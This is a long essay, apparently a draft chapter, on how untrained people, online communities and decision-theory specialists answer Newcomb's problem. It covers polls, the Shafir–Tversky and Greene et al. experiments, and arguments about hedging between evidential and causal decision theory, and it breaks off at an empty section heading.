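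In 2017 the decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered all the polls and surveys of Newcomb's problem they could find. Most of the populations outside academic philosophy leaned towards one box, and the largest samples came closest to an even split. The Veritasium result does not fit well with the idea that small polls mostly reach enthusiasts and that the lean fades as the audience widens. Its sample is three-quarters the size of the Guardian's, but its margin is 33 points instead of 7.

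The two audiences may have differed from the start, or the Guardian's debate may have changed its readers' choices. If one in three Guardian readers would have taken two boxes before the debate, as in Veritasium's audience, then a short newspaper exchange changed the two-box share by about 13 points, as much as the whole difference between undergraduates and faculty in 2009. But the readers had heard from both Ahmed and Edmonds, and nobody polled them beforehand. The comparison is at most a reason to run the same poll with and without the arguments.

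### Less Wrong

Less Wrong's 2012 survey is the outlier. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 726 respondents chose one box, 78 chose two, 53 were unsure, 86 didn't understand the question and 240 left it blank. One-boxers were 61% of all respondents and 90% of those who took a side. The two annual Less Wrong surveys in Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection also had very large one-box majorities.

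Unlike the untrained Guardian readers, many of these people have read a good deal of decision theory. They are better thought of as students of a rival school of thought, which makes them more interesting for studying the effects of instruction.

Carl Shulman, who opened the discussion, pointed out that atheism and physicalism, which are associated with two-boxing among philosophers, are popular on Less Wrong. If anything, these views should have made readers more likely to two-box.

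Shulman suggested that part of the explanation was that posts about decision theory on the site had almost all argued for one-boxing or taken it for granted. The readers were also less philosophically sophisticated on average than professionals, so they were less likely to know the best replies. He also mentioned social pressure, and thought opinion might shift if academic decision theorists came and argued for two-boxing, or if one-boxing became less of a local norm.

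Readers might also have been hedging between EDT and CDT because of the lopsided stakes. Shulman polled them on their confidence, which he called a weak test of this. A majority said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident. This is at most slight evidence against hedging, because it is unclear what respondents meant by confidence. If they meant confidence in a theory, most of them had little uncertainty to hedge against, but a hedger could also be 99% confident that one-boxing is the thing to do.

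One participant credited the result to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's best-known writer, who argued forcefully for one-boxing on the grounds that rational people should win. A commenter suggested self-selection instead. He said he had met the problem elsewhere and already found one-boxing obvious, and he suspected that many people who stayed on the site had found its way of thinking natural from the start.

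The odds of one-boxing were about 9.3 to 1 on Less Wrong, 2 to 1 in Veritasium's audience and 1.15 to 1 among Guardian voters. For selection alone to explain the gap, one-boxers would have to be between five and eight times as likely as two-boxers to join Less Wrong and answer its survey. For conversion alone to explain it, between 71% and 79% of the two-boxers who arrived at the site would have to become one-boxers. Both requirements are large compared with those for philosophers, where a selection factor of 2.7 or a conversion rate of 44% would be enough to explain the difference between undergraduates and specialists.

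A mixture of selection and persuasion is easier to believe. If one-boxers were twice as likely as two-boxers to join the site, and readers started out like Veritasium's audience, about half of the two-boxers who joined would have to change their minds. A forum whose leading writers all agree could plausibly persuade that many over several years, especially if they were unsure of their first answer.

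Another participant suggested posing the problem to people with the typical Less Wrong background who had not read about it there. If they also favoured one box by nine to one, the posts would have had little influence on readers' choices. Comparing new readers with long-time ones would also help, although two-boxers may be more likely to leave the site.

Without that check, the Less Wrong results don't prove that teaching changes people's choices. But they make it hard to maintain that exposure to decision theory naturally leads people to take two boxes. Specialists favour two-boxing by more than three to one, while this community, which has also read about the problem at length, favours one-boxing by nine to one. If teaching does affect the choice, its effect must depend heavily on who teaches.

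### How firm the lean to one box is

In all of these polls, people chose whether to answer. The last column of the table shows how much more likely one-boxers would have to be to respond than two-boxers for an evenly divided audience to produce each result.

| Poll | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who take a side | Advantage in responding needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scientific American* letters, 1973 | 89 | 37 | 71% | 2.4 times |
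| Less Wrong, 2012 | 726 | 78 | 90% | 9.3 times |
| Guardian, 2016 | about 17,040 | about 14,810 | 53.5% | 1.15 times |
| Veritasium, by March 2026 | about 16,000 | about 8,000 | about 67% | 2 times |

If Guardian readers were evenly split, the poll's result would only require one-boxers to have been 1.15 times as likely as two-boxers to vote. A difference that small could arise because one side found the debate more fun, and a sample of 31,854 does not correct for it. The poll is thus compatible with an even split among the paper's readers, or with a slight majority for two boxes. Explaining away the other results would require a much larger difference. One-boxers might have been twice as likely to click on a poll about a puzzle, but there's no particular reason to think so.

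The polls also measured different things. Readers of both *Scientific American* and the Guardian had seen an argument for each side before they responded. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* remarks that the letters to *Scientific American* partly reported which argument people found more persuasive. The same is true of the Guardian responses, so neither poll is a good guide to what someone would say on first hearing the problem. The predictor was a superior being in 1973 and a supercomputer in 2026, and readers may find it easier to believe that one of them could affect the past.

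*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a forum post whose author found a near-even split among friends and colleagues, suggests that people choose differently mainly because they frame the same premises differently. The letters from Heppe and Gilbert fit this view well, as does Edmonds's change of mind. Asimov's letter doesn't, since he accepted that the predictor would almost certainly be right and took both boxes anyway. The four polls recorded only people's answers, so they can't show how common each kind of reasoner is.

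The polls also involved no real money. Voters lose nothing by giving up an imaginary $1,000, and the imaginary million is so much larger that it may outweigh every other consideration. One participant in the Less Wrong discussion said he would take one box because he wouldn't risk a million for an extra thousand over arguments that bored him. When someone asked what he would do if the opaque box held at most $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times out of 1,000, he said he would take both, then edited his comment to say he would still take one. A poll that varied the sum in this way could show how many one-boxers are following a principle and how many are put off by the size of the possible loss.

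Ordinary readers probably lean towards one-boxing, since the two polls outside Less Wrong with substantial margins both favoured it, more than fifty years apart. The size of the majority is much less certain, and could be anything from just over half to about 70%. Guardian voters were only about nine percentage points less likely to two-box than the philosophers who took a side in 2020, a difference that slightly uneven turnout could produce. They were about 31 points less likely to two-box than the specialists in decision theory, and it would take considerable bias to produce a difference that large, even though there were only 45 specialists.

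## Experiments with people who have no training in decision theory

Nobody checked whether the people who answered these polls had understood the problem. Experimenters can check this and control what participants read before choosing. In most such experiments, as in the polls, a majority chose one box. But in one experiment two-thirds of the participants chose both boxes, though they apparently had no more training than participants in the other experiments.

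### A computer program that didn't exist

According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants chose one box. The sample is too small to settle much (the 95% interval is 69% to 97%), and it is unclear whether the participants realised that their choice had no effect on the prediction. Some may have thought that their choice could affect the past.

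Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule that out in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) by replacing the mysterious predictor with a computer program. Neal (2026) quotes their instructions in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Forty participants had just answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, earning points worth money. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers throughout the session and predicted what they would do next. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. According to the instructions, 92% of the people who had chosen only Box B so far had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had chosen both.

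A participant who treats her choice as evidence would expect 230 points from taking only Box B (0.92 × 250) and 62.5 from taking both boxes (0.17 × 250 + 20). Whatever Box B holds, though, taking both yields 20 points more. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took only Box B and 14 took both. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for this share just includes 50%.

Shafir and Tversky thought that without backward causation there was no reason to take one box. They attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", which means acting as though you could influence something without believing that you can. An example is a gambler who throws the dice harder when she needs a six, even though she doesn't believe it helps.

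They also read the result as a case of nonconsequential reasoning, in which people don't work through what they would do in each possible situation. A person who knew whether Box B was full or empty would presumably take both boxes in either case. If she takes only one when she doesn't know, she seems to be doing so only because she doesn't know. Some participants showed the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemmas they played in that session. They cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, but not when they knew, whichever choice the other player had made.

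An evidential decision theorist has a good answer to this. While you don't know what is in the box, your choice is evidence about its contents, and under evidential decision theory (EDT) you should take only that box. Once you know the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them, and you should take both boxes. So people who switch may be following EDT rather than failing to think things through. The same goes for the prisoner's dilemma if you expect the other player to decide much as you do. Calling the 26 one-boxers quasi-magical thinkers therefore assumes that EDT is wrong. It may be, but the experiment can't show that, and magical and evidential thinkers would both take one box.

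### Was it really Newcomb's problem?

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, argues that Shafir and Tversky didn't give their participants a true Newcomb problem. The MIT program and its record were made up. The program's claimed accuracy was also 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, whereas Neal's definition of the problem requires the same accuracy for both. He gives neither point much weight, since both accuracies were high and the participants seem to have believed them.

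His complaint about the stakes is more serious. They were around one dollar, so the participants may have cared about something other than the money. If 250 points were worth a dollar, the 20 points in Box A were worth eight cents, and plenty of people would give up eight cents to see whether a computer had predicted their choice correctly. The whole session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to think about the final question. With so little at stake, participants also had little reason to doubt what they had read about the program.

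Ahmed raised a different objection in 2014, that participants may have assumed the program worked by detecting their first inclination. A participant who notices that she is inclined to take only Box B can then infer that the program probably predicted one-boxing and that the box is probably full. Her final choice gives her no further evidence, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little evidence that participants thought of the program in this way. If they had, and had reasoned as Ahmed describes, fewer of them should have one-boxed.

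So the 65% is weak evidence about how people would behave with a million dollars at stake. Its advantage over the polls and the later online studies is that Shafir and Tversky recorded choices made for real points, rather than opinions about what to choose. Most participants still chose one box, though the majority was too small to rule out chance.

It may be possible to run their experiment honestly, with a real predictor. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how participants moved the mouse while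 the task was being explained and while they decided. From these movements they predicted 73% of the decisions before participants made them. With boxes of 20 and 250 points, EDT favours one box when the predictor is right more than 54% of the time, so even a fairly crude predictor would be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices.

An overall success rate can be misleading. If 73% of people take one box, a program that always predicts "one box" will be right 73% of the time. But it will also fill the opaque box for every participant, so a participant can't infer anything about the contents from her choice. The relevant figures are the program's separate success rates for one-boxers and two-boxers.

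Neal works out how to make those two rates equal. Suppose that 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who always predicts the majority choice of a person's group will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If she instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 14% of the larger one, she will be right about 77% of both.

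Neal's predictor has to lie at first to find out how people in each group choose. She tells a trial group that she is, say, 80% accurate and observes their choices. If those choices show that she can't reach 80%, she recruits new people and claims a lower figure, repeating this until she can achieve the accuracy she claims. What she tells later participants about her accuracy is then true. But they can't know too much about her method. A participant who knew which group they were in, and how often the predictor filled the box for that group, would already know their chances of finding the money, whatever they chose. They should then take both boxes under either theory.

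### One game show, two opposite majorities

The two most informative experiments are in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which Preston Greene, Andrew J. Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen published in *Synthese* in 2024. The figures that follow are from their manuscript.

Participants imagined themselves on a game show, in a version of the problem adapted from Joyce's book. The host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already predicted which you will do. Before you came on, the show put $1 million in your bank account if the machine predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if it predicted that you would take the money. You can't check your account. This version has no boxes, but refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing and taking it to two-boxing.

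The two studies used nearly the same story and came out in opposite ways.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment site | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | From information it collected before the show |
| Comprehension questions about the problem | 2 | 4 |
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People kept | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
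| Two-boxers | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |
| 95% interval for two-boxers | 9–24% | 56–75% |

The two-box share rose by 51 percentage points, with an interval of about 38 to 62. This increase is far too large to be due to chance, and is nearly four times the difference between undergraduates and faculty in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey.

Greene and colleagues had expected a one-box majority in both studies. For the second, they added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about you before you arrive and uses it to predict what you will do, to discourage the idea that the machine sees the future. They also doubled the number of comprehension questions and recruited from Prolific, another website where people take part in studies for pay.

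In both studies, the researchers excluded about 71% of the participants. To be included, participants had to pass attention checks, follow instructions, and correctly answer four questions about an unrelated story in which they have forgotten whether they have already taken a pill that causes pain or pleasure. Some of those excluded may therefore have understood the game show used to present Newcomb's problem.

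The results are still uncertain because so many participants were removed. In Study 1, the 84 one-boxers were 24% of the people recruited, so one-boxers could have been anywhere from 24% to 96% of the full group, depending on how the people removed would have answered. In Study 2, two-boxers could have been anywhere from 19% to 90%. The extremes are implausible, but the results describe only the most attentive 29% of two groups of online workers. The manuscript also doesn't mention whether participants were asked if they had studied philosophy or seen the problem before.

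### What the extra questions might have done

The extra comprehension questions are the closest these experiments come to a lesson. In Study 1, participants worked out how much they would get if they refused the $1,000 and the machine had predicted it ($1 million), and if they took the $1,000 and the machine had predicted that ($1,000). Both questions assume that the machine is right, so participants who answered them had more or less done the one-boxer's calculation.

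Study 2 added questions about the machine being wrong. Participants now had to work out that if they took the $1,000 after the machine had predicted a refusal, they would leave with $1,001,000. Refusing after the same prediction would leave them with $1 million, and this comparison is half of the dominance argument. Greene and colleagues suspect that these questions mattered more than the added sentence. They think people tacitly assume that things which always go together must be causally connected, and that picturing the machine's mistakes dispels this assumption by making it clear that their choice doesn't affect whether the money is there.

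They credit the questions mainly because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how the prediction worked, yet still found a majority for one box. But Shafir and Tversky's participants had also read that the predictor made mistakes, and that 17% of the people who took both boxes had found the 250 points anyway. Even so, 65% of the participants took one box. The Guardian's readers had seen the whole dominance argument, and a small majority of them still favoured one box. If thinking about a mistaken predictor does lead people to take both boxes, it doesn't always have that effect.

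The manuscript prints one of the four questions twice. The repeated question is what you would get by taking the $1,000 after the machine had predicted that you would refuse it, and no question covers taking it after the machine had predicted that you would take it. This may be only a typing error in the manuscript. If participants saw the same list, they calculated the biggest prize in the game twice and never calculated the $1,000 that a two-boxer can nearly always expect. That would push people towards two-boxing, whereas the questions in Study 1 probably pushed them towards one-boxing.

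The comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions, because all three changes came at once and nobody assigned participants to the studies at random. Prolific's users may differ from Mechanical Turk's. The extra questions may have changed how people thought, but wrong answers also got people excluded. Someone who can't take seriously the idea that a machine with a perfect record might be wrong is likely to answer wrongly when a question assumes that it is, and is also likely to be a one-boxer. Excluding such people raises the two-box share without changing anyone's choice, which is also a problem with the surveys of philosophers.

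Unless Prolific's users were different to begin with, though, selection of this kind can't be the full explanation, and what people read must have changed some of their answers. If 15% of the 320 people recruited for Study 2 had been two-boxers from the start, as in Study 1, there would have been about 48 of them. The study ended with 61, more than it would have had even if it had kept all 48.

Researchers could find out which fairly cheaply by recruiting from one site and randomly assigning people to the old questions or the new ones, with or without the sentence about the machine. To reliably detect a 20-point difference between two groups, they would need about 93 usable answers per group, which means recruiting about 320 people per group if they again removed 71%. They should also record what the removed participants chose. Best of all, they could ask some people to choose both before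 and after the comprehension questions.

### Two-boxers who are glad to hear it

After choosing, participants in both studies imagined waking up with no memory of their choice and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Joyce describes a reflective two-boxer who takes the $1,000 but hopes to learn that she refused it. Greene and colleagues predicted that untrained two-boxers would answer the same way, but most did not.

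| Choice, and what the person would prefer to learn | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the $1,000, prefers to learn that she took it | 9 | 56 |
| Took the $1,000, prefers to learn that she refused | 6 | 5 |
| Refused, prefers to learn that she refused | 76 | 30 |
| Refused, prefers to learn that she took it | 8 | 1 |

In Study 2, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. Given the machine's record, that is close to preferring news that you have $1,000 to news that you have $1 million. Only the other five gave Joyce's combination of answers, compared with six in Study 1, which had far fewer two-boxers.

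Joyce's combination came from 6% of all participants in Study 1 and 5% in Study 2, even though two-boxing more than quadrupled. Whatever changed the majority's choice between the studies didn't lead more people to reason as causal decision theorists say they do. Even that 5 or 6% may be partly noise, because eight people in Study 1 refused the $1,000 and then preferred to learn that they had taken it, a combination that neither theory explains.

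Participants may have repeated their first answer because the two questions came one after the other with the same two options, and few people like to say they hope they did the opposite of what they just did. Some may also have thought the second question was about which decision they would be proud of.

The answers in Study 2 may not show causal reasoning, because some participants may not have believed that the machine could predict them. A participant might think of herself as unpredictable, or the questions about the machine's mistakes might have made it seem unreliable. If she thinks it does no better than chance in her own case, taking the $1,000 gives her $1,000 more and is no evidence about the million. EDT would then also recommend taking it, and she would be pleased to learn that she had, so her answers would match those of the 56. The comprehension questions would not have detected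 her doubt, since they covered payoffs and not how likely the machine was to be right.

In Study 2, 86 of the 92 participants gave matching answers to the two questions. All 86 could be following EDT if the one-boxers trusted the machine and the two-boxers didn't. That explanation is probably too simple, and some participants surely gave the matter less thought. Still, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* uses the phrase "implicit causalists" in its published abstract, and choosing two boxes isn't enough to show that someone is one.

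The researchers also used the pill story to test whether two-boxing is linked to future bias, the common preference for having pains in the past and pleasures in the future. Two-boxers often argue that the contents of the box are already settled, so they might also care less about the past in general. In Study 1, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased, and in Study 2 the figures were 38% and 42%. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

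### A doubt of one in a thousand

Ninan (2014) offers a more respectable explanation of one-boxing than magical thinking. He argues that anyone who faces the problem should slightly suspect that their choice causally affects what is in the opaque box. At the usual stakes, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking one box if their credence in this is above 0.1%.

People could easily suspect that the game show's machine sees the future, because no known machine has made two million predictions without an error, and participants in Study 1 weren't told how this one worked. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that even in Study 2, a reader could suppose that the information the machine collects includes facts from the future. Most people wouldn't read the sentence that way, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the machine sees the future is enough to favor taking only one box.

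Neal reaches a similar conclusion without backward causation. He argues that predicting people almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view, where anything that works like a mind is one, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell that she was simulated. So you might be the simulation, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to put the money in. If the simulated you wants the real you to be rich, a chance of about one in a thousand that you are the simulation is again enough to justify taking one box on causal grounds. Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor is an ordinary one who is right 70% or 80% of the time.

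Ninan also points to cases where people don't reason like one-boxers. Imagine that smoking were harmless, but that a gene caused both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would then be evidence of having the gene, but few people think that a smoker should give up to avoid that evidence. Yet the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Ninan argues that if people were guided by evidence, they should feel inclined to abstain, and since they don't, something else must explain their answers about the boxes. Defenders of EDT can reply, along the lines of Ahmed's point about Shafir and Tversky, that a smoker already knows she craves cigarettes, so lighting one gives her no further evidence about her genes, and the case may therefore differ from Newcomb's problem.

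Ninan's explanation is also less plausible when the stakes are small. In Shafir and Tversky's task, a participant gave up 20 points for a chance at 250, so she would have needed a credence of 8% that her choice affected Box B. That is high for a belief in backward causation, but less so for a suspicion that somebody was cheating. Shafir and Tversky evidently worried about this suspicion, since they told participants to announce their choice to the person in charge so that the program could not change its guess afterwards. This may not have reassured a suspicious participant, because she still announced her choice just before she learned what was in the box.

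Raising the host's offer from $1,000 to $100,000 would separate the explanations. A person who refuses because of a faint doubt about causation should now accept, because her doubt would have to exceed 10% to justify refusing. A convinced evidential decision theorist should still refuse, as long as she thinks the machine is right more than 55% of the time. If most one-boxers switched, that would suggest that they had refused the $1,000 to avoid risking the million, and not because they disagreed with the specialists in principle.

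### How much of the gap could be misunderstanding?

In 2020, 78% of the specialists who took a side were two-boxers. The rate among untrained participants was 63 percentage points lower in Study 1 but only 12 points lower in Study 2, with an interval from 26 points below the specialists to 5 points above. Some new wording and two more questions, in a single paid session, may have brought people with no known training to roughly the specialists' rate.

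Misunderstanding could account for at most about four-fifths of the gap between Study 1's participants and the specialists, and only if the whole change between the studies came from a better grasp of the problem. Some of the change may instead come from the recruitment site, the removal of people who failed the questions, or the repeated question, if participants saw it. Study 1 also had an unusually low share of two-boxers. About a third of Veritasium's audience and 46.5% of the Guardian's voters were two-boxers, although nobody tested their comprehension.

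A good part of the gap in verdicts probably comes from differences in how people understand the problem, although these experiments don't show whether that part is a quarter or three-quarters. It could in principle be zero, since the change of site alone could explain everything, but that seems unlikely. The two pools of American online workers would have to differ greatly, and there are good reasons to expect causal suspicions to matter. Letter writers in 1973 expressed them openly, and at the usual stakes even a suspicion too slight to mention would be enough to affect the choice.

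Two-boxers would have especially weak grounds here for arguing that people come round to the causal view once they understand the problem, because the comprehension questions tested whether participants knew the payoffs, which evidential and causal decision theorists agree about. This style of argument uses the "understanding/acceptance principle" discussed by Stanovich and West (1999), on which a better understanding of a sound rule of reasoning makes people more inclined to follow it. Replying to later work of theirs in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2000) said there is little evidence that anyone can apply the principle successfully.

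The participants' preferences about what to learn also suggest that the untrained two-boxers in Study 2 do not reason as specialists do. A causal decision theorist who trusts the machine takes the $1,000 and expects to find no million in her account. Only five of 92 people gave answers that fit this description. If the others learned anything from the two added questions, it was to take the money, and perhaps to doubt the machine, rather than to distinguish good news from good results.

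## Whether a stated answer reveals how someone would choose

Bourget and Chalmers's question, "one box or two boxes?", could divide decision theorists who agree completely about Newcomb's problem, because some might report what they think is rational and others what they would do. Suppose a hundred decision theorists all think that taking both boxes is rational, but would all take one box anyway, to be safe. If 78 of them report what they think is rational and 22 report what they would do, the result will match the split among specialists in 2020.

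Specialists do disagree, but nobody knows how much of the recorded split comes from reading the question differently. It would help to ask respondents separately what is rational and what they would do. Someone can answer the two questions differently without being confused or dishonest, and people trained in decision theory know the reasons better than most.

### Hedging between theories

A student who mostly believes CDT after a course may still take one box, because much more is at stake according to EDT. Suppose her credence is *c* in EDT and 1 − *c* in CDT, and she multiplies each theory's stakes by her credence in it. With the 99% predictor, one-boxing comes out ahead when its $979,000 advantage under EDT, multiplied by *c*, exceeds two-boxing's $1,000 advantage under CDT, multiplied by 1 − *c*. That happens when *c* is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%, so under this method a student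 who is 99.8% sure of CDT should still take one box.

The calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to her as the thousand, the threshold rises to about 1%, which is still very low.

Nozick, a two-boxer himself, concluded in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that nobody should have absolute confidence in either line of reasoning. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, explain why by changing the amount in the transparent box. Someone with absolute confidence in the dominance argument would take both boxes even if the transparent one held a single dollar, and someone with absolute confidence in expected utility would leave it behind even if it held nearly a million, but few people would do either.

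We can learn a lot about a person's credences from the amount in the transparent box at which she switches to taking both boxes. With the 99% predictor and a possible million in the opaque box, she takes only the opaque box if her credence in EDT is above the amount in the transparent box divided by $980,000. This threshold is 1% when the transparent box holds $9,800, 10% at $98,000 and 50% at $490,000. A course might lower a student's credence in EDT from 60% to 5%. She would then say that two-boxing is rational, and the amount at which she starts taking both boxes would fall from $588,000 to $49,000. But with the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, she would take one box both before and after the course.

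Nozick thought that both principles had real force, and that a person should weight each option's evidential and causal value by how much force each principle has. He didn't describe these weights as uncertainty about which theory is correct. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, keeps the weighted sum but uses the person's credences in the theories as the weights, so a good argument for CDT should shift weight toward causal value. On Nozick's version, a student who still gives evidential value some weight after hearing the argument may already understand it fully.

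MacAskill's main evidence for hedging between decision theories is a pair of cases, which he, Vallinder and colleagues retell in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the gum seems reckless. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million and a stick of gum. Here, taking only the opaque box seems reckless. But if the predictor is never wrong, evidential decision theory (EDT) favours one box in both cases and causal decision theory (CDT) favours two, so a firm believer in either theory should give the same answer in both. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT than according to CDT.

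That result doesn't prove that people hedge between theories, because a slight suspicion that the choice affects the contents would produce the same pattern. Schmidtz and Wright think this suspicion explains much of the appeal of one-boxing. They imagine the opaque box on a distant stage, with thumping noises coming from below and a predictor who moonlights as a magician. They then imagine somebody offering you the extra thousand as you walk out with the opaque box under your arm, and they see nothing controversial about accepting it. A committed evidential decision theorist would object that refusing is still good news about what the box contains, if the predictor was forecasting this very decision. Handing participants the sealed box before they choose, without changing the sums, would help to separate the two explanations, because only people who suspect a trick should become more willing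 to take the thousand.

### Can the stakes be compared?

Weighing $979,000 against $1,000 assumes that the theories measure value on the same scale. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty often doubt that such comparisons are possible. Consequentialism may favour killing one person to save five, while a theory of strict rights forbids it, and neither theory provides a way to weigh the lives saved against the right violated.

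MacAskill and colleagues reply that EDT and CDT don't have this problem. On both theories, the chooser should maximise expected value by her own values, and the theories differ only in which probabilities they use. A dollar, or a life saved, is worth the same to her whichever theory is correct. Comparing the theories this way doesn't always favour EDT, because EDT doesn't always have more at stake. With $900,000 in the transparent box and a predictor that is 99% accurate, one-boxing is better by only $80,000 according to EDT, while two-boxing is better by $900,000 according to CDT.

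The reply is convincing for Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs are the same sums of money under both theories, but it doesn't show that a person ought to hedge. She might instead follow "My Favourite Theory", the rule of acting on whichever theory she thinks most likely, and take both boxes as soon as her credence in CDT passes 50%. She may also be unsure which of these rules to use, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and don't claim to have solved it.

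They have a good argument that uncertainty about which theory is right should count for something. Suppose you face a version of the problem in which ten lives are at stake according to EDT and one according to CDT. Before choosing, you can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which theory is right. You would do better to keep the $5 and take one box if EDT is correct, or keep it and take both if CDT is. So neither theory recommends buying the book, but refusing to spend $5 when lives depend on the answer seems absurd.

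Hedging can also hide a person's theory almost completely. *The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that an altruist who mostly believes CDT should usually act as EDT recommends. In a very large universe, many people much like her may face similar decisions. Her choice is evidence about theirs, which multiplies the stakes according to EDT but not according to CDT. If she acted as the paper recommends, an observer who saw only her choices would take her for an evidential decision theorist.

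Thirty-five of the 45 specialists who took a side in 2020 favored taking both boxes. If they meant that they would take both at the usual stakes, and they hedge between decision theories by weighing the dollars at stake, each must be more than 99.9% sure of causal decision theory. That is a lot of confidence on a question that divides their field, so many of them probably either reported what they think is rational, rather than what they would do, or reject hedging. Their answers don't distinguish these possibilities.

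### If you're so smart

Someone who is certain of CDT can still think that one-boxers have the better disposition. Gibbard and Harper (1978) concluded in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that if a good predictor pays people for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded", and causal theorists have repeated this point ever since.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational act produced the money. He then asked whether one-boxers must also accept this moral, and concluded, with regret, that they don't have to.

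Lewis imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standard of evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose that one-boxing is irrational by that standard. Then one-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it, and it isn't irrational after all. Supposing that two-boxing is irrational, or that the options tie, also leads to a contradiction. An evidential decision theorist can therefore never expect, while choosing, that the option her theory rejects will make her richer, whereas a causal decision theorist does expect this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently treat their wealth as a reason to favor one-boxing, and two-boxers can consistently deny that it is one.

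In his 1999 book, Joyce presents the argument as a conversation between Irene, who refused the $1,000 and is rich, and Rachel, who took it and isn't. Irene asks why Rachel didn't refuse it too. Rachel answers that the predictor knew she was the type to take the $1,000, so the million was never in her account and $1,000 was the most she could get. When asked, Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene. Irene thinks this settles the matter, but Joyce says that Rachel is only wishing for Irene's options and would still take the $1,000 if she had them.

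*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) describes a two-boxer who defends herself by arguing that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. By that measure, Irene, who took only one box, was given a fortune and left $1,000 behind. But this defence requires a new version of causal decision theory. Gallow sides with Lewis's more modest conclusion that the argument from wealth doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

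### The experts who shock themselves

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) turns the argument from wealth into a short play about training. Professor Causey shows a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around his laboratory and keeps sticking his finger into what look like electrical outlets, getting a painful shock each time. He explains that he does this to get fewer shocks.

Each outlet scans the brains of people who approach and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock remotely if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it, though nobody has ever heard the melody. The outlet's program is set before the person decides, and touching is better under either program.

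Neutra worries about the children, cats and students who wander through the building. Causey tells her they are fine. The cats rarely touch an outlet, and one that does gets a shock and learns to stay away. The freshmen know how the outlets work but keep their fingers out because they haven't taken his advanced course in causal decision theory, so only the trained experts get hurt.

Causal theorists can answer that Causey could only choose between a shock and a worse shock, because the outlet had already predicted a touch, so choosing the milder one is no embarrassment. They can add that anyone who works near such outlets would benefit from becoming the sort of person who leaves them alone. Causey may have been foolish not to change himself or find another job, but neither mistake would show that he should have kept his finger out once the outlet had made its prediction. Evidential theorists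 dispute the first answer because they disagree about which outcomes are available to a person.

Elga treats EDT just as badly as CDT in the next scene, and he isn't trying to show that CDT is false. Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra for Neutra's own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire it today, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Firing is therefore evidence that Neutra will have received one shock in total instead of twenty. When Neutra tries to tell Evidentia what happened last week, Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would make shocking Neutra pointless.

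Neutra thinks that both professors are mad. But the two situations have the same structure, and Elga thinks that the details mislead us in our reactions to at least one of them. For instance, we may suspect that the outlets are ordinary. Training in either causal or evidential decision theory would give Neutra a consistent pair of answers. A convinced causal theorist would touch the outlet and refuse to fire, and a convinced evidential theorist would do the opposite. An untrained person may well refuse to do either, in which case neither theory describes her disposition.

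### What the predictor makes of a course

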